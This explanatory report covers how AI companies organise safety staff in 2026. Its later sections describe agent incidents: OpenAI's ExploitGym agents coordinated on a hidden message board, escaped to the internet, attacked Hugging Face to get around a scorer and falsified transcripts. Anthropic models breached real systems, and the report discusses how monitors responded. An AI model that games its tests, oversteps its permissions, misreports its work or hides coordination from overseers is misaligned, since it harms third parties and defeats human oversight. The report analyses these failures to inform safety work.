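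Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, repeated the Financial Times's claim that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, then added OpenAI's denial the next day. A spokesperson said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI that improves itself, all reporting to Jain, its head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story. Constantin conceded that she should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, relied on the same Financial Times story, so the two articles are not independent evidence for the claim.

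OpenAI and the Financial Times describe much the same arrangement, in which senior staff own separate subjects within existing teams and nobody seems to have lost a job. They disagree about whether people organised this way are still a team. OpenAI's denial is accurate if a team means people who share a task and a manager. If it means a group that works together under its own leader, the Financial Times is right, and OpenAI's reply named Jain rather than the Head of Preparedness.

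The practical issue is who assesses risks that span more than one team's subject. Constantin wrote that no single team now held "the whole picture". A new model might be somewhat better than the last one at both breaking into computers and running AI experiments. The cybersecurity lead may accept its hacking ability because the model will stay in a test environment, and the self-improvement lead may accept its research ability because that environment will contain it. Each would be relying on a limit that the other's results put in doubt. Somebody has to compare the two assessments, and by OpenAI's account that is Jain, who also runs every other safety team. She may do it well. A dedicated team would have had more time for the comparison but no more power to act on its findings.

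### Robinson's essay and the model OpenAI held back

David Robinson worked at OpenAI for three and a half years and helped draft its preparedness framework, which sets out the dangerous abilities the company tests for and the safeguards they call for. He left in 2026 and published an essay in The Atlantic that autumn. According to People Matters, he argued that the public debate should look deeper than particular rules or laws: "We need to talk about culture."

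Robinson wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" and so fails to take enough care. Chen had written in his memo that models and releases were coming faster, so the claim about speed does not depend on trusting a former employee. Chen wanted to organise safety work so that it could keep up, but Robinson thought the pace itself made sufficient care impossible.

Robinson particularly objected to "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and strengthening safeguards as problems appear. The practice lets engineers learn things from millions of users that no laboratory test would reveal. Microsoft improved its fuzzing in the same way after the animated cursor attack. But the practice works only if the company survives each mistake and can correct it. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* reports that Robinson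 feared an irreversible loss of control, and that he cited the Hugging Face attack and a later case in which a "kill switch" failed to stop an agent.

Robinson wanted AI companies to run like nuclear plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning. That would mean changing procedures and schedules as much as attitudes. Extra layers help less if they are all rushed to meet the same launch date, as the example of the two inspection teams showed. Robinson also asked for "new science" to control systems that act on their own, so his argument about culture leaves plenty for technical specialists to do. He thought perhaps he should have stayed and argued for change from inside, but found this next to impossible at the speed the company was moving.

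OpenAI answered that it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. A spokesperson said, "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down."

In late September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within what its users had authorised it to do. OpenAI was competing hard for customers at the time, so holding back a new model probably hurt its business. The decision is evidence against the prediction that the merger would leave nobody able to stop a launch.

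The decision is weaker evidence for Chen's other claim, that merged teams deal with problems earlier. OpenAI abandoned the release only weeks before it was due. A final check seems to have caught the fault, and a separate safety team can also provide a final check. If the merger had already been working as Chen intended, safety researchers might have dealt with the fault during training. But the model may have been well into development by July, in which case the merger came too late to affect it much.

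The circumstances were also unusual, because after the attack on Hugging Face and the training pauses that followed, another runaway agent would have been a commercial and legal disaster for OpenAI. The company therefore had self-interested reasons to do what was safe. A harder test would be a launch that safety staff opposed when the company was under little public pressure and a rival was about to release something similar. It also matters who made the decision. Safety staff had real authority if they could have blocked the release themselves, but if the decision belonged to executives who took their advice, future executives might not take it.

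A model can also cause harm while it is used only inside the company. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in an internal evaluation. Brundage had warned colleagues in 2024 that decisions about internal use would become increasingly important.

### Three dismissals

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety staff. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). Korbak was the main technical contact for METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI models and had examined the attack at OpenAI's request. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager.

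The three published a letter on 8 October and gave their own accounts on social media:

| | Reason the researcher says OpenAI gave | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | Talking too much to outside safety organisations | He removed sensitive details first and kept his managers informed |
| Wang | Looking at an executive's email | She had access for recruiting, opened a message by mistake and reported it at once |

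Korbak said he received his reason verbally, without details. He believed the real cause was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Developers can often read the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, but some newer designs make this harder. The letter denied that any of the three had leaked information about those designs to the press.

OpenAI replied the next day in a statement that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) prints in full. The company said an investigation had found a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter", and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It also told Forlini there had been a pattern of violations, but did not describe them. Employers often have good reasons to keep such details private, including fairness to the people they have dismissed,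 but a company that had fired critics would also benefit from withholding them. The public evidence doesn't show whether OpenAI fired the researchers for a breach of trust or for their criticism.

The firings could affect other employees even if they were justified. According to the letter, the company had been writing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation, and Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* quotes the letter's warning about "fear and unclear rules". Employees who do not know what Korbak did wrong cannot be sure of avoiding it, so their safest course is to tell outside experts as little as possible. A written rule about what staff may share, with a named person to approve doubtful cases, would remove much of this uncertainty without requiring OpenAI to discuss the three researchers.

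They had addressed the letter to the board and its Safety and Security Committee, among others. If safety staff report to research managers, the committee is one of the few places they can take an objection those managers have rejected, so its value depends on whether staff dare to use it. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the researchers feared that the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement.

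Their letter also asked OpenAI not to use the firings as an excuse to stop working with METR, and the company granted that request. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, lists METR as one of four outside organisations that will examine models and safeguards from inside the company. Altman had earlier promised outsiders "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot programme appeared much more restrictive.

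## Where xAI, Anthropic and Google put safety work

OpenAI kept its safety staff when it placed them under a research executive. xAI, which Elon Musk founded to make the chatbot Grok, seems to have let its safety team disappear in February 2026. Anthropic has specialist safety teams but says the whole company is responsible for safety. Google has moved some safety staff away from the people who build its models.

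### xAI's missing team

By mid-February 2026, half of xAI's twelve founders had left. One of the last to go was Jimmy Ba, who had led both research and safety, according to Fortune (2026). Two former employees then told The Verge anonymously that xAI neglected safety. Futurism repeats their remarks. One called safety a "dead org at xAI", and the other said that to Musk "safety means censorship, in a sense". The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* gives a similar account but also relies on The Verge, so the evidence still comes from two anonymous people who had recently left.

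*Half of xAI's Co-Founders Are Gone. The Safety Team Went With Them*, by the pseudonymous blogger Moth, quotes Musk's reply that "everyone's job is safety" and that xAI's approach was not "some fake department with no power to assuage the concerns of outsiders". Musk added that Tesla and SpaceX have no safety teams and make the safest car and the safest rocket. Moth wrongly puts the founders' departures 18 months after xAI's launch, when the gap was about 31 months.

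Musk's complaint about fake departments is sometimes fair. Silicon Valley Bank's risk staff changed their model when it produced unwelcome results, and OpenAI's Superalignment team could not get the chips the company had promised it. But abolishing a powerless department does not give the remaining engineers any more power to object. A company can instead give the department more authority, as the *Columbia* investigators recommended for NASA's safety staff.

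Grok's worst public failure happened while xAI still had safety staff. In late December 2025, users began asking Grok to undress women in photographs. Moth cites the researcher Genevieve Oh, who counted about 6,700 sexualised images an hour over one day in January, and a separate analysis in which 2% of 20,000 images appeared to show people aged 18 or younger. Norman Mu, who led a safety team at xAI, did not announce his departure until February. The lack of a safety team therefore cannot explain the images, but the team may have lacked the authority to prevent them.

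In his farewell post, Mu listed what his team had produced, including xAI's first official risk management framework and its first model cards, which are short reports on a model's abilities and tests. In the framework, from August 2025, xAI said it would assign an owner to each major risk, such as cyberattacks or loss of control, which is more specific than making safety everyone's job. xAI also set a limit on dishonesty, but a model could meet it even if it lied in just under half the cases on a test of honesty under pressure. Moth reports that the head of product safety and the head of model behaviour left along with Mu, so it is unclear who owns the risks now.

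SpaceX bought xAI that February and has since renamed it twice. In May, xAI, Microsoft and Google arranged to give the US government early access to their models. This lets outsiders look for problems but doesn't make anyone at xAI responsible for fixing them.

In June a former employee, Devin Kim, made similar complaints under his own name in a lawsuit, which Reuters covered in *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (Claims Journal, 2026). Kim joined xAI in 2024 and rose to a senior position. He says that Ba rejected the safety measures he proposed, then fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to give company leaders a presentation on AI safety. The companies did not immediately respond to Reuters, and no court has tested the claims. According to Kang's *xAI Safety* (2026), a former xAI engineer, apparently Kim, also told a New York City Council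 hearing about his dismissal and about risks in Grok.

Unlike the anonymous sources, Kim says Musk expected xAI to test its models properly and that Ba ignored this. The accounts may describe different periods, or Kim may have misjudged what Musk wanted. If Kim is right, Ba was able to defeat the policy on his own because he sat between the engineers and Musk and ran both research and safety. A safety team that reported directly to Musk or the board could have gone around him.

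### Tesla and SpaceX

Musk's comparison is misleading because SpaceX and Tesla both employ safety specialists, whatever they call them. SpaceX has had a vice president for build and flight reliability for years. Bill Gerstenmaier, who took over that job in 2021, had run NASA's human spaceflight programme. Tesla appointed a vice president for environment, health and safety in 2017, and its engineers have their own crash laboratory. NASA also had to certify SpaceX's crew capsule before the company could fly astronauts regularly, and American regulators can force Tesla to recall cars, but no American agency has to approve a chatbot before its release.

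Musk's claims about the products have some support. Teslarati, a site that mostly covers Tesla, reports that the Model 3 was the safest new car in Europe for 2025 in tests by Euro NCAP, a crash-testing organisation. SpaceX's Falcon 9 had an excellent record for a rocket by the end of 2025, with more than 500 launches, two failures in flight and one explosion on the launch pad that destroyed a satellite.

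Crash tests are less informative about Tesla's driver-assistance software, which is more like Grok because it makes decisions. Tesla compares the US average distance between crashes with the distance for drivers using the software. Electrek (2026) objects that drivers use the software mostly on highways, that Teslas are newer than the average car, and that Tesla owners are older and richer than other drivers.

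A difference in roads alone can make driving software look safer. Suppose every car has one crash per million miles on highways and three on other roads. If the average driver does 30% of their miles on highways, the average rate is 2.4 crashes per million miles. Software that drivers use on highways for 90% of its miles will have a rate of 1.2, so it will look twice as safe even if it prevents no crashes.

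A company that builds safe rockets can still run unsafe factories. In 2023 Reuters documented at least 600 previously unreported injuries at SpaceX, including amputations and one death, and some employees blamed a lax safety culture. SpaceX has defended its record and says it provides extensive safety training.

The most important difference between rockets and AI models is whom a failure hurts. A rocket that explodes does not deliver its satellite, so everyone at the company loses, from the welders to the sales staff. Grok could produce sexual images of strangers and still please the users who asked for them. Making safety everyone's job works better when a failure hurts the people doing the job, as Russell's comparison with fusion also suggests.

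### Anthropic's teams and its promise to pause

Anthropic told a Bloomberg columnist that safety was embedded across its key teams and "not siloed into one function". This is somewhat similar to Musk's view, but Anthropic also has safety specialists. Jan Leike joined in 2024 to lead alignment research after resigning from OpenAI. Chris Olah, who helped write *Concrete Problems*, leads work on understanding what happens inside models. Other teams test models for dangerous abilities and try to detect misuse.

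Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, staff reported on how dangerous a model's abilities were and whether the safeguards were adequate. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decided whether the model was safe enough and informed the board. Staff could report breaches of the policy to the officer anonymously.

The officer at that time was Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who was also Anthropic's chief science officer, so both people who could refuse a release were also responsible for producing models. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is another check. Its members own no shares in the company and can choose a majority of its directors. The trust is more independent than Kaplan, but it influences releases through the board, and its approval is not required for each one. None of these people clearly has independent authority,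 and the arrangement did not prevent Anthropic's models from breaking into other organisations' systems during tests in 2026.

In its original policy, from 2023, Anthropic promised that if a model became too dangerous for the company's existing safeguards, it would pause until those safeguards were adequate, regardless of what other companies did. Anthropic dropped this promise in a rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026. It no longer commits to pausing if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy relies more on published plans for safety work and regular reports on risk.

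Kaplan told TIME that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping model training while its rivals went ahead. That may be true. If the company with the best safeguards pauses and a careless one takes its place, the world could be in more danger. Anthropic would also lose the customers and the advanced models that its safety researchers depend on.

A conditional promise to pause does little in a close race. Suppose three companies each agree to pause a dangerous project if they are at least six months ahead, but the gaps between them are only two months. None of them has to pause, even if all three believe the project is too dangerous. Each company also judges its own lead and has a commercial reason to conclude that it is too small. An unconditional promise by all three would avoid this problem, though one company's promise would not bind the others. Anthropic's old promise was also weaker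 than it looked, because the company could rewrite the policy when the promise became inconvenient.

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, had resigned earlier in February. According to Mint, he wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". The complaint is serious and he was in a position to know, but he doesn't name a decision in that passage that outsiders could examine, so it is hard to say whether he was referring to the policy.

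### Google moves the responsibility team

Google has moved some safety staff closer to its model builders and others further away. In April 2024 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in *Building for our AI future* that some responsibility teams had recently joined a central trust and safety group. He also announced that responsible-AI teams in Google's research division would join DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". OpenAI gave much the same reason for its merger two years later.

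In August 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that about 90 people would move from DeepMind to Google's global affairs division, which handles lobbying and public policy (summarised in Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*). Their work included testing models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and studying how chatbots affect people psychologically. Google said that many of its teams work on safety, and that bringing the responsibility teams closer together would give them more influence over models and products.

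Some members of the team feared the opposite. They expected to have less access to the work of the people developing Gemini, Google's main AI model, and thought this would make it harder to know which questions to ask. They also worried about the independence of their research. Some asked to transfer to teams that were staying in DeepMind, but Google refused.

Google said in 2024 that it wanted safety staff close to the models, and in 2026 that it wanted them close to one another. Both arrangements have advantages. Someone who studies chatbots and mental health may learn a lot from colleagues doing similar work elsewhere in Google, but someone testing for biological risks needs to know what went into the next model and when it will be ready.

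The move separates the team from the managers responsible for delivering Gemini. But global affairs has to persuade governments that Google's products deserve light regulation, so a finding that Gemini could help make a chemical weapon would be awkward for that department too. A researcher there might find it easier to criticise a launch date but harder to publish the reason. The former OpenAI employee who described communications staff reviewing research was worried about a similar conflict.

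Google has not moved all its safety work. Observer's *Google DeepMind’s 3 Founders Are Now Shaping A.I. From Very Different Posts* (2026) reports that DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg leads its technical AGI safety teams. Google had also put policy and safety under one executive before. Tom Lue, a DeepMind vice president, oversees its legal and public policy teams and its frontier safety and governance teams, according to Stanford's short biography *Tom Lue*.

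The responsibility team moved during a difficult period for DeepMind. Demis Hassabis gave up day-to-day management of the laboratory in August, and his successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, reports to Pichai. The title of Nolan (2026), *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, suggests the pressure the laboratory was under. The move is unlikely to make it easier for the team to delay a late model. However, Hassabis says in Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that he will keep advising DeepMind's leaders, and nobody outside Google can yet compare the team's influence before and after the move.

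### What a headcount misses

In March 2026 the business intelligence firm Glass.ai estimated that 373 people worked full time on making AI safe at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, about 3.4% of the companies' combined workforce of more than 11,000. Anthropic accounted for 119 of them. A Bloomberg columnist had commissioned the estimate after the companies refused to give her their own figures.

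Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public sources to count people working on alignment, security and the effects of chatbots on mental health. According to Mint, it also looked for people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", temporary safety fellows, and participants in programmes that pay for reports of security flaws. The method could miss employees who say little about their work online and could include people who are not full-time staff.

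OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all said the estimates were too low, but none offered another number. Anthropic said its figure "materially understates" how many people worked on reducing the risks of advanced AI. xAI did not reply.

The objection could make a large difference. If the other 10,600 or so employees spent an average of 5% of their time on safety, they would do as much safety work as about 530 full-time specialists, more than Glass.ai found in total, although two hours a week would not make any of them a specialist. The companies could settle much of the argument by publishing how many people work mainly on safety and how much time others spend on it.

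Headcounts also change when companies reorganise. Moving 90 people to Google's global affairs division could reduce a count of DeepMind's safety staff by 90 without anyone losing a job. And headcounts don't measure authority, which Superalignment lacked.

### Why everybody may leave it to somebody else

In 1985 the sociologist Andreas Diekmann described what he called the volunteer's dilemma, in which shared responsibility can fail even when everybody wants the same result. Suppose *n* engineers notice the same fault. Whoever reports it loses *K*, perhaps in time or in trouble with a manager. If at least one of them reports it, everybody gains *U*, which is larger than *K*; otherwise nobody gains anything.

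Each engineer would report the fault if she knew nobody else would, but would rather let a colleague do it. If they cannot agree on who should act and all think alike, each will stay silent with some probability *q*. Diekmann looked for the value of *q* at which silence and reporting are equally attractive.

Reporting gives an engineer *U* − *K* for certain. Silence gives her *U* unless all the other *n* − 1 engineers are silent too, which has probability *q*^(*n* − 1), so its expected value is *U*(1 − *q*^(*n* − 1)). The two choices have equal expected value when *q*^(*n* − 1) = *K*/*U*. At that point, the chance that all *n* engineers stay silent is *q*^*n* = (*K*/*U*)^(*n*/(*n* − 1)).

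If reporting costs a fifth of what each person stands to gain, the results are:

| Engineers who notice the fault | Chance that each one reports it | Chance that nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |
| 100 | 1.6% | 19.7% |

Adding people does not help because each of them relies more on the others. In a very large group the chance of silence approaches *K*/*U*, here 20%, but never exceeds it. Musk's approach could therefore work fairly well where people risk almost nothing by speaking up, as is supposed to be the case on an aircraft carrier's deck. One of The Verge's sources described xAI very differently: "You survive by shutting up and doing what Elon wants." If Kim's allegations are true, somebody could lose their job for speaking up there.

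It also matters whether managers listen. Suppose there is only a 40% chance that they will act on a report, however many people make it. The expected benefit of a report falls to 0.4*U*, so the cost is now half the benefit. The chance that none of a hundred engineers reports the fault rises from about 20% to about 50%. If the chance that managers act is 20% or less, nobody has a selfish reason to report anything. This may be why NASA's formal permission to stop an operation had so little effect.

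A named owner removes the dilemma because, as in the first row, one person knows that nobody else will act, so reporting is worthwhile. This is a good argument for the risk owners in xAI's framework. But an owner can act only on faults she hears about, and the other engineers may stop looking for them once the job is hers.

A reward for reporting offsets some of its cost, *K*, and a penalty for knowingly staying silent makes silence less attractive. If either is worth three-quarters of *K*, the chance that all of a hundred engineers stay silent falls from about 20% to 5%. Anonymous reporting can also lower *K* by protecting people from retaliation. However, rewards attract trivial reports, and it is often hard to prove what somebody noticed, which makes penalties difficult to apply.

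Diekmann's model probably exaggerates the danger of large groups. In *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (2017), Jacob Goeree, Charles Holt and Angela Smith had people play the game for money in groups of different sizes. Individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as the model predicts, but the chance that nobody volunteered went down. Some people seem to volunteer even when they would expect to earn more by not volunteering. Engineers can also talk to each other and agree on who will report a fault, and many care about the people it might hurt.

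In other ways the model is too optimistic. It assumes that one report is enough, although several engineers objected to the *Challenger* launch without stopping it. It also assumes that everyone who sees a fault recognises it. Engineers who have never heard of reward hacking can mistake a robot that has learned to cover up the mess for one that cleans very well. Asking more of them to watch it will not help much unless somebody teaches them what to look for.

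## The agent incidents of summer 2026

OpenAI's staff saw the company's agents misbehave at least three times before hundreds of the agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. By the end of that month, Anthropic had found that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests. The companies have published unusually detailed accounts of what the AI and the people around it did, so we can ask whether preventing the incidents would have required changing the AI or what those people did.

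### Two months of warnings

The attack came from a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. Most of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and some on GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. They were supposed to work without direct internet access or contact with one another. OpenAI had turned off its usual safeguards because it wanted to measure everything the models could do. But the agents needed to install software, and they got it from a shared internal server. OpenAI set out the sequence in a technical report that August:

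| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left a first message for other agents on the server, during training | |
| About 26 May | Reached the internet through the server | An OpenAI team noticed the messages and the internet access |
| 26–27 June | Took control of the server, during ExploitGym | On-call staff traced an alert to the test and advised that it could continue |
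| 4–7 July | Overloaded the server | Staff discovered the takeover, rebuilt the server and restarted the tests |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again and started a new message board | |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face caught and contained the attack |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face announced the attack |
| 19–20 July | Broke further into OpenAI's own systems | After a new alert, OpenAI made the connection and told Hugging Face |
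| 21 July | | OpenAI told the public |

Hugging Face found the attack before OpenAI did. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI got in touch the day after the breach was announced, but only as a customer worried about its own data. It learned of its part in the attack nine days after the break-in began, and told Hugging Face the same day.

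The longer delay began more than six weeks before the attack, when an OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and getting onto the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some signs and failed to act on others. In June, before OpenAI merged its safety and research teams, the alert reached people whose job was to deal with it, but they misjudged it. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know how much the agents' messages mattered, although the June responders had identified the message board. The engineers' memos before Three Mile Island failed in much the same way.

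### What METR found

OpenAI invited METR to study the agents' behaviour. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at the company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

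Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents were looking for the answers to their test, and OpenAI's report gives a similar explanation, but METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had a way to produce passing answers. They expected the scorer to check how they had got those answers and disqualify them. They attacked another company to get around this check, which, as far as METR knows, OpenAI had never built. If METR is right, keeping the answers off the internet would not have been enough to prevent the attack.

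Agents joined the attack even after recognising that it was outside their assigned task. Some also tampered with the records of their own work, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

The test encouraged some of this. By OpenAI's count, 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and some of those may have had no solution. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

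METR's evidence has limits. The researchers relied heavily on AI agents to analyse about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long. OpenAI also set the scope and could remove non-public information from the report. METR acknowledges that it considered whether harsh treatment would discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of its decisions about the text.

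The scope left out how OpenAI had investigated the incident and what it planned to change. The public therefore has an independent account of what the agents did, but relies mostly on OpenAI for what its staff did. OpenAI's account of the June decision is fairly credible, because the company had little to gain by inventing a mistake, but it may be less complete on the reasons for that decision. According to The Decoder, METR later called for independent investigations of root causes, including whether particular training runs had taught the behaviour and whether a developer's remedies would work.

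### Anthropic's three breaches

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the tests ran in an outside organisation's environment, where someone had left internet access open by mistake, so the models did not have to break out.

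Anadolu Agency reported that the tests went back to April, so some of the evidence may have gone unnoticed for about three months. Yet Anthropic reported the breaches nine days after OpenAI's announcement prompted it to look. Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts, after the tests ended. It did not say in its August post when it told the three organisations.

Anthropic blames the incidents on one failure of operational security and two failures of alignment. The first alignment failure was motivated reasoning. The models initially believed that their surroundings were simulated, and may have interpreted signs of the real internet to fit that belief. The second was recklessness, since the models were willing to do harm to finish a narrow exercise. But the testers had also misled the models. The instructions said there was no internet access, and in one test the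 fictional target had the same name as a real website.

In a fourth case, the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, which makes it harder to blame the open connection alone.

Much less is publicly known about a third set of incidents, in Australia. California's lawsuit against OpenAI alleges that the company's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The article does not say how the models got in, who noticed, or when the Australian government found out, so it gives no basis for dividing the blame between the models and the company.

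### Sorting the causes

The companies and METR report two groups of causes. Each row pairs something the models did with a condition that allowed it or made it worse.

| Model behaviour | Organisational condition |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents kept looking for ways to pass tasks they could not solve | **Configuration:** the test included tasks that may have been impossible, and agents shared a server |
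| OpenAI's agents joined an attack they recognised as out of scope | **Supervision:** staff let the June test continue, and OpenAI was not yet monitoring agents' reasoning in such tests |
| Anthropic's models discounted signs that they were on the real internet | **Contractors:** an outside tester left the connection open, and Anthropic relied largely on that one setting |
| Models learned in training that cheating could pay | **Pace:** Anthropic was producing training tasks faster than it could check them |
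| OpenAI's agents learned from one another's messages | **Reporting:** the leaders of incident response did not understand what the messages meant |

The fourth row is the hardest to divide, because a model's habits come partly from the tasks people train it on. In one of OpenAI's training tasks, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. The agent found a way to access the original, copied it and earned the reward. OpenAI later found that over the course of one of the relevant training runs, agents tried more often to get around the limits of their environment.

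In April, Anthropic froze changes to its main training tasks for about a month and found faults in more than 10% of them. Even after that, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the automatic checks as false alarms, much as OpenAI's staff had underestimated the alert in June.

Late reporting at OpenAI may even have changed the models. Some of the agents that started the July message board had been in training while the earlier board and the internet connection were available. If OpenAI had closed both in May, when a team first noticed them, the research model would have had less chance to learn to use them. The model's apparent fault in July was partly the result of OpenAI's inaction in May.

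### Would one repair have been enough?

Two experiments separately tested how a model's surroundings and its training affect its behavior. OpenAI found that the same models' tendency to attack computer systems during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software it uses for ordinary ChatGPT customers. Anthropic trained a model on 80 tasks that were open to cheating, then put it in simulations based partly on the Hugging Face attack. The model broke out of its simulated environment and attacked simulated companies. In the same simulations, the model without that training and several of Anthropic's public models did not behave nearly as badly.

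Both factors therefore matter, at least in the companies' own tests, but neither test reproduces the real event. In Anthropic's, another AI model simulated the results of every action, and OpenAI measured how often models attacked rather than how 1,200 of them would behave together. If the hundredfold reduction had applied evenly in July, about seven agents would have joined the attack instead of 700, and it is unclear how far seven would have got.

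**Better organisation alone** would probably have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI could have stopped the test on 27 June, or kept it off after 5 July until someone had explained why the agents took over the server. Instead, it repaired the weaknesses it had found and restarted the tests within two days. About a day later, the agents were back on the internet through a different flaw. The staff could have foreseen that the agents would look for another flaw, even though they could not have fixed one that nobody had discovered.

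Closing the internet connection correctly would also have prevented Anthropic's three breaches in the form they took. It could not have helped in the British case, where the test required internet access and the model went beyond what it was allowed to do.

**Better alignment alone** would have been enough for Hugging Face too, if the agents had reliably stopped at the edge of their task. But the test involved tens of thousands of agents, so each would have had to be very reliable. Suppose 20,000 agents each independently have a 1 in 10,000 chance of trying to break out. The chance that at least one tries is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^20,000, or about 86%. To keep it below 5%, each agent's chance would have to be less than about 1 in 390,000. A lone agent would have been less dangerous, since METR found that the group reached goals no member could have reached alone. But the agents were not independent,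 because one that found the message board could draw others in.

Better alignment is a less certain remedy for Anthropic's breaches. A more cautious model would have stopped when it saw signs that the system was real. But a conscientious human tester with the same false instructions might also have attacked the wrong website. Better alignment could not have helped much unless someone had also given the model accurate information.

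The smaller causes differ in how much fixing them would have helped. Removing the impossible tasks would have eliminated most of what the agents discussed, but some agents also cheated on solvable tasks. Better reporting between teams could have prevented the attack only if somebody had then stopped the tests. Pace is the hardest cause to assess. Anthropic says it fell behind in checking its training tasks, but a slower schedule helps only if people spend the extra time checking.

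### What the companies changed

| Changes to the models | Changes to the organisation |
|---|---|
| OpenAI is expanding training that rewards honesty and discourages cheating | OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold |
| OpenAI is training agents to resist messages from unverified sources | OpenAI monitors more of its agents' reasoning and is defining who can stop a run |
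| Anthropic is repairing or removing training tasks that reward cheating | Anthropic paused its riskier training for several weeks and outside hacking tests of unreleased models until new precautions were in place |
| Anthropic is studying how cheating in training leads to wider misbehaviour | Anthropic set rules for outside testers, who must check that a test is sealed before it begins |

One large effort belongs in the right-hand column but came before the disclosures. In April Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new features. By early summer most of the teams had met the targets required for returning to their old jobs. Yet Anthropic admits that it overlooked evaluations in this effort, especially those run by outsiders, where the breaches happened. Too few of the company's many security staff were looking at that risk.

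OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down: the Hugging Face attack and early signs that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI used the two-week pause to strengthen and attack its own research systems and to expand monitoring. A pause is useful mainly for work of this kind. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on the day the company connected its agents to Hugging Face, describes an earlier, similar pause with another model. When staff saw failures that the tests had missed, OpenAI withdrew access, wrote new tests based on those failures, and then restored limited access.

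The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. OpenAI believes the new monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI made that judgement in hindsight, and in June an alert had not been enough.

The companies' monitors also differ in what happens if nobody acts. Anthropic's new monitor for its hacking tests blocks a suspicious action, ends the task and then alerts a person. OpenAI's monitor alerts a person, who is expected to pause the activity if staff cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. In August OpenAI was still working on a way to stop tests automatically if nobody responded.

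An incident on 20 September suggests this difference matters. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports the state's allegation that an agent escaped during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI's systems allegedly detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours until people intervened. No court has tested the claim. If it is true, monitoring had improved since June, but the response was still too slow.

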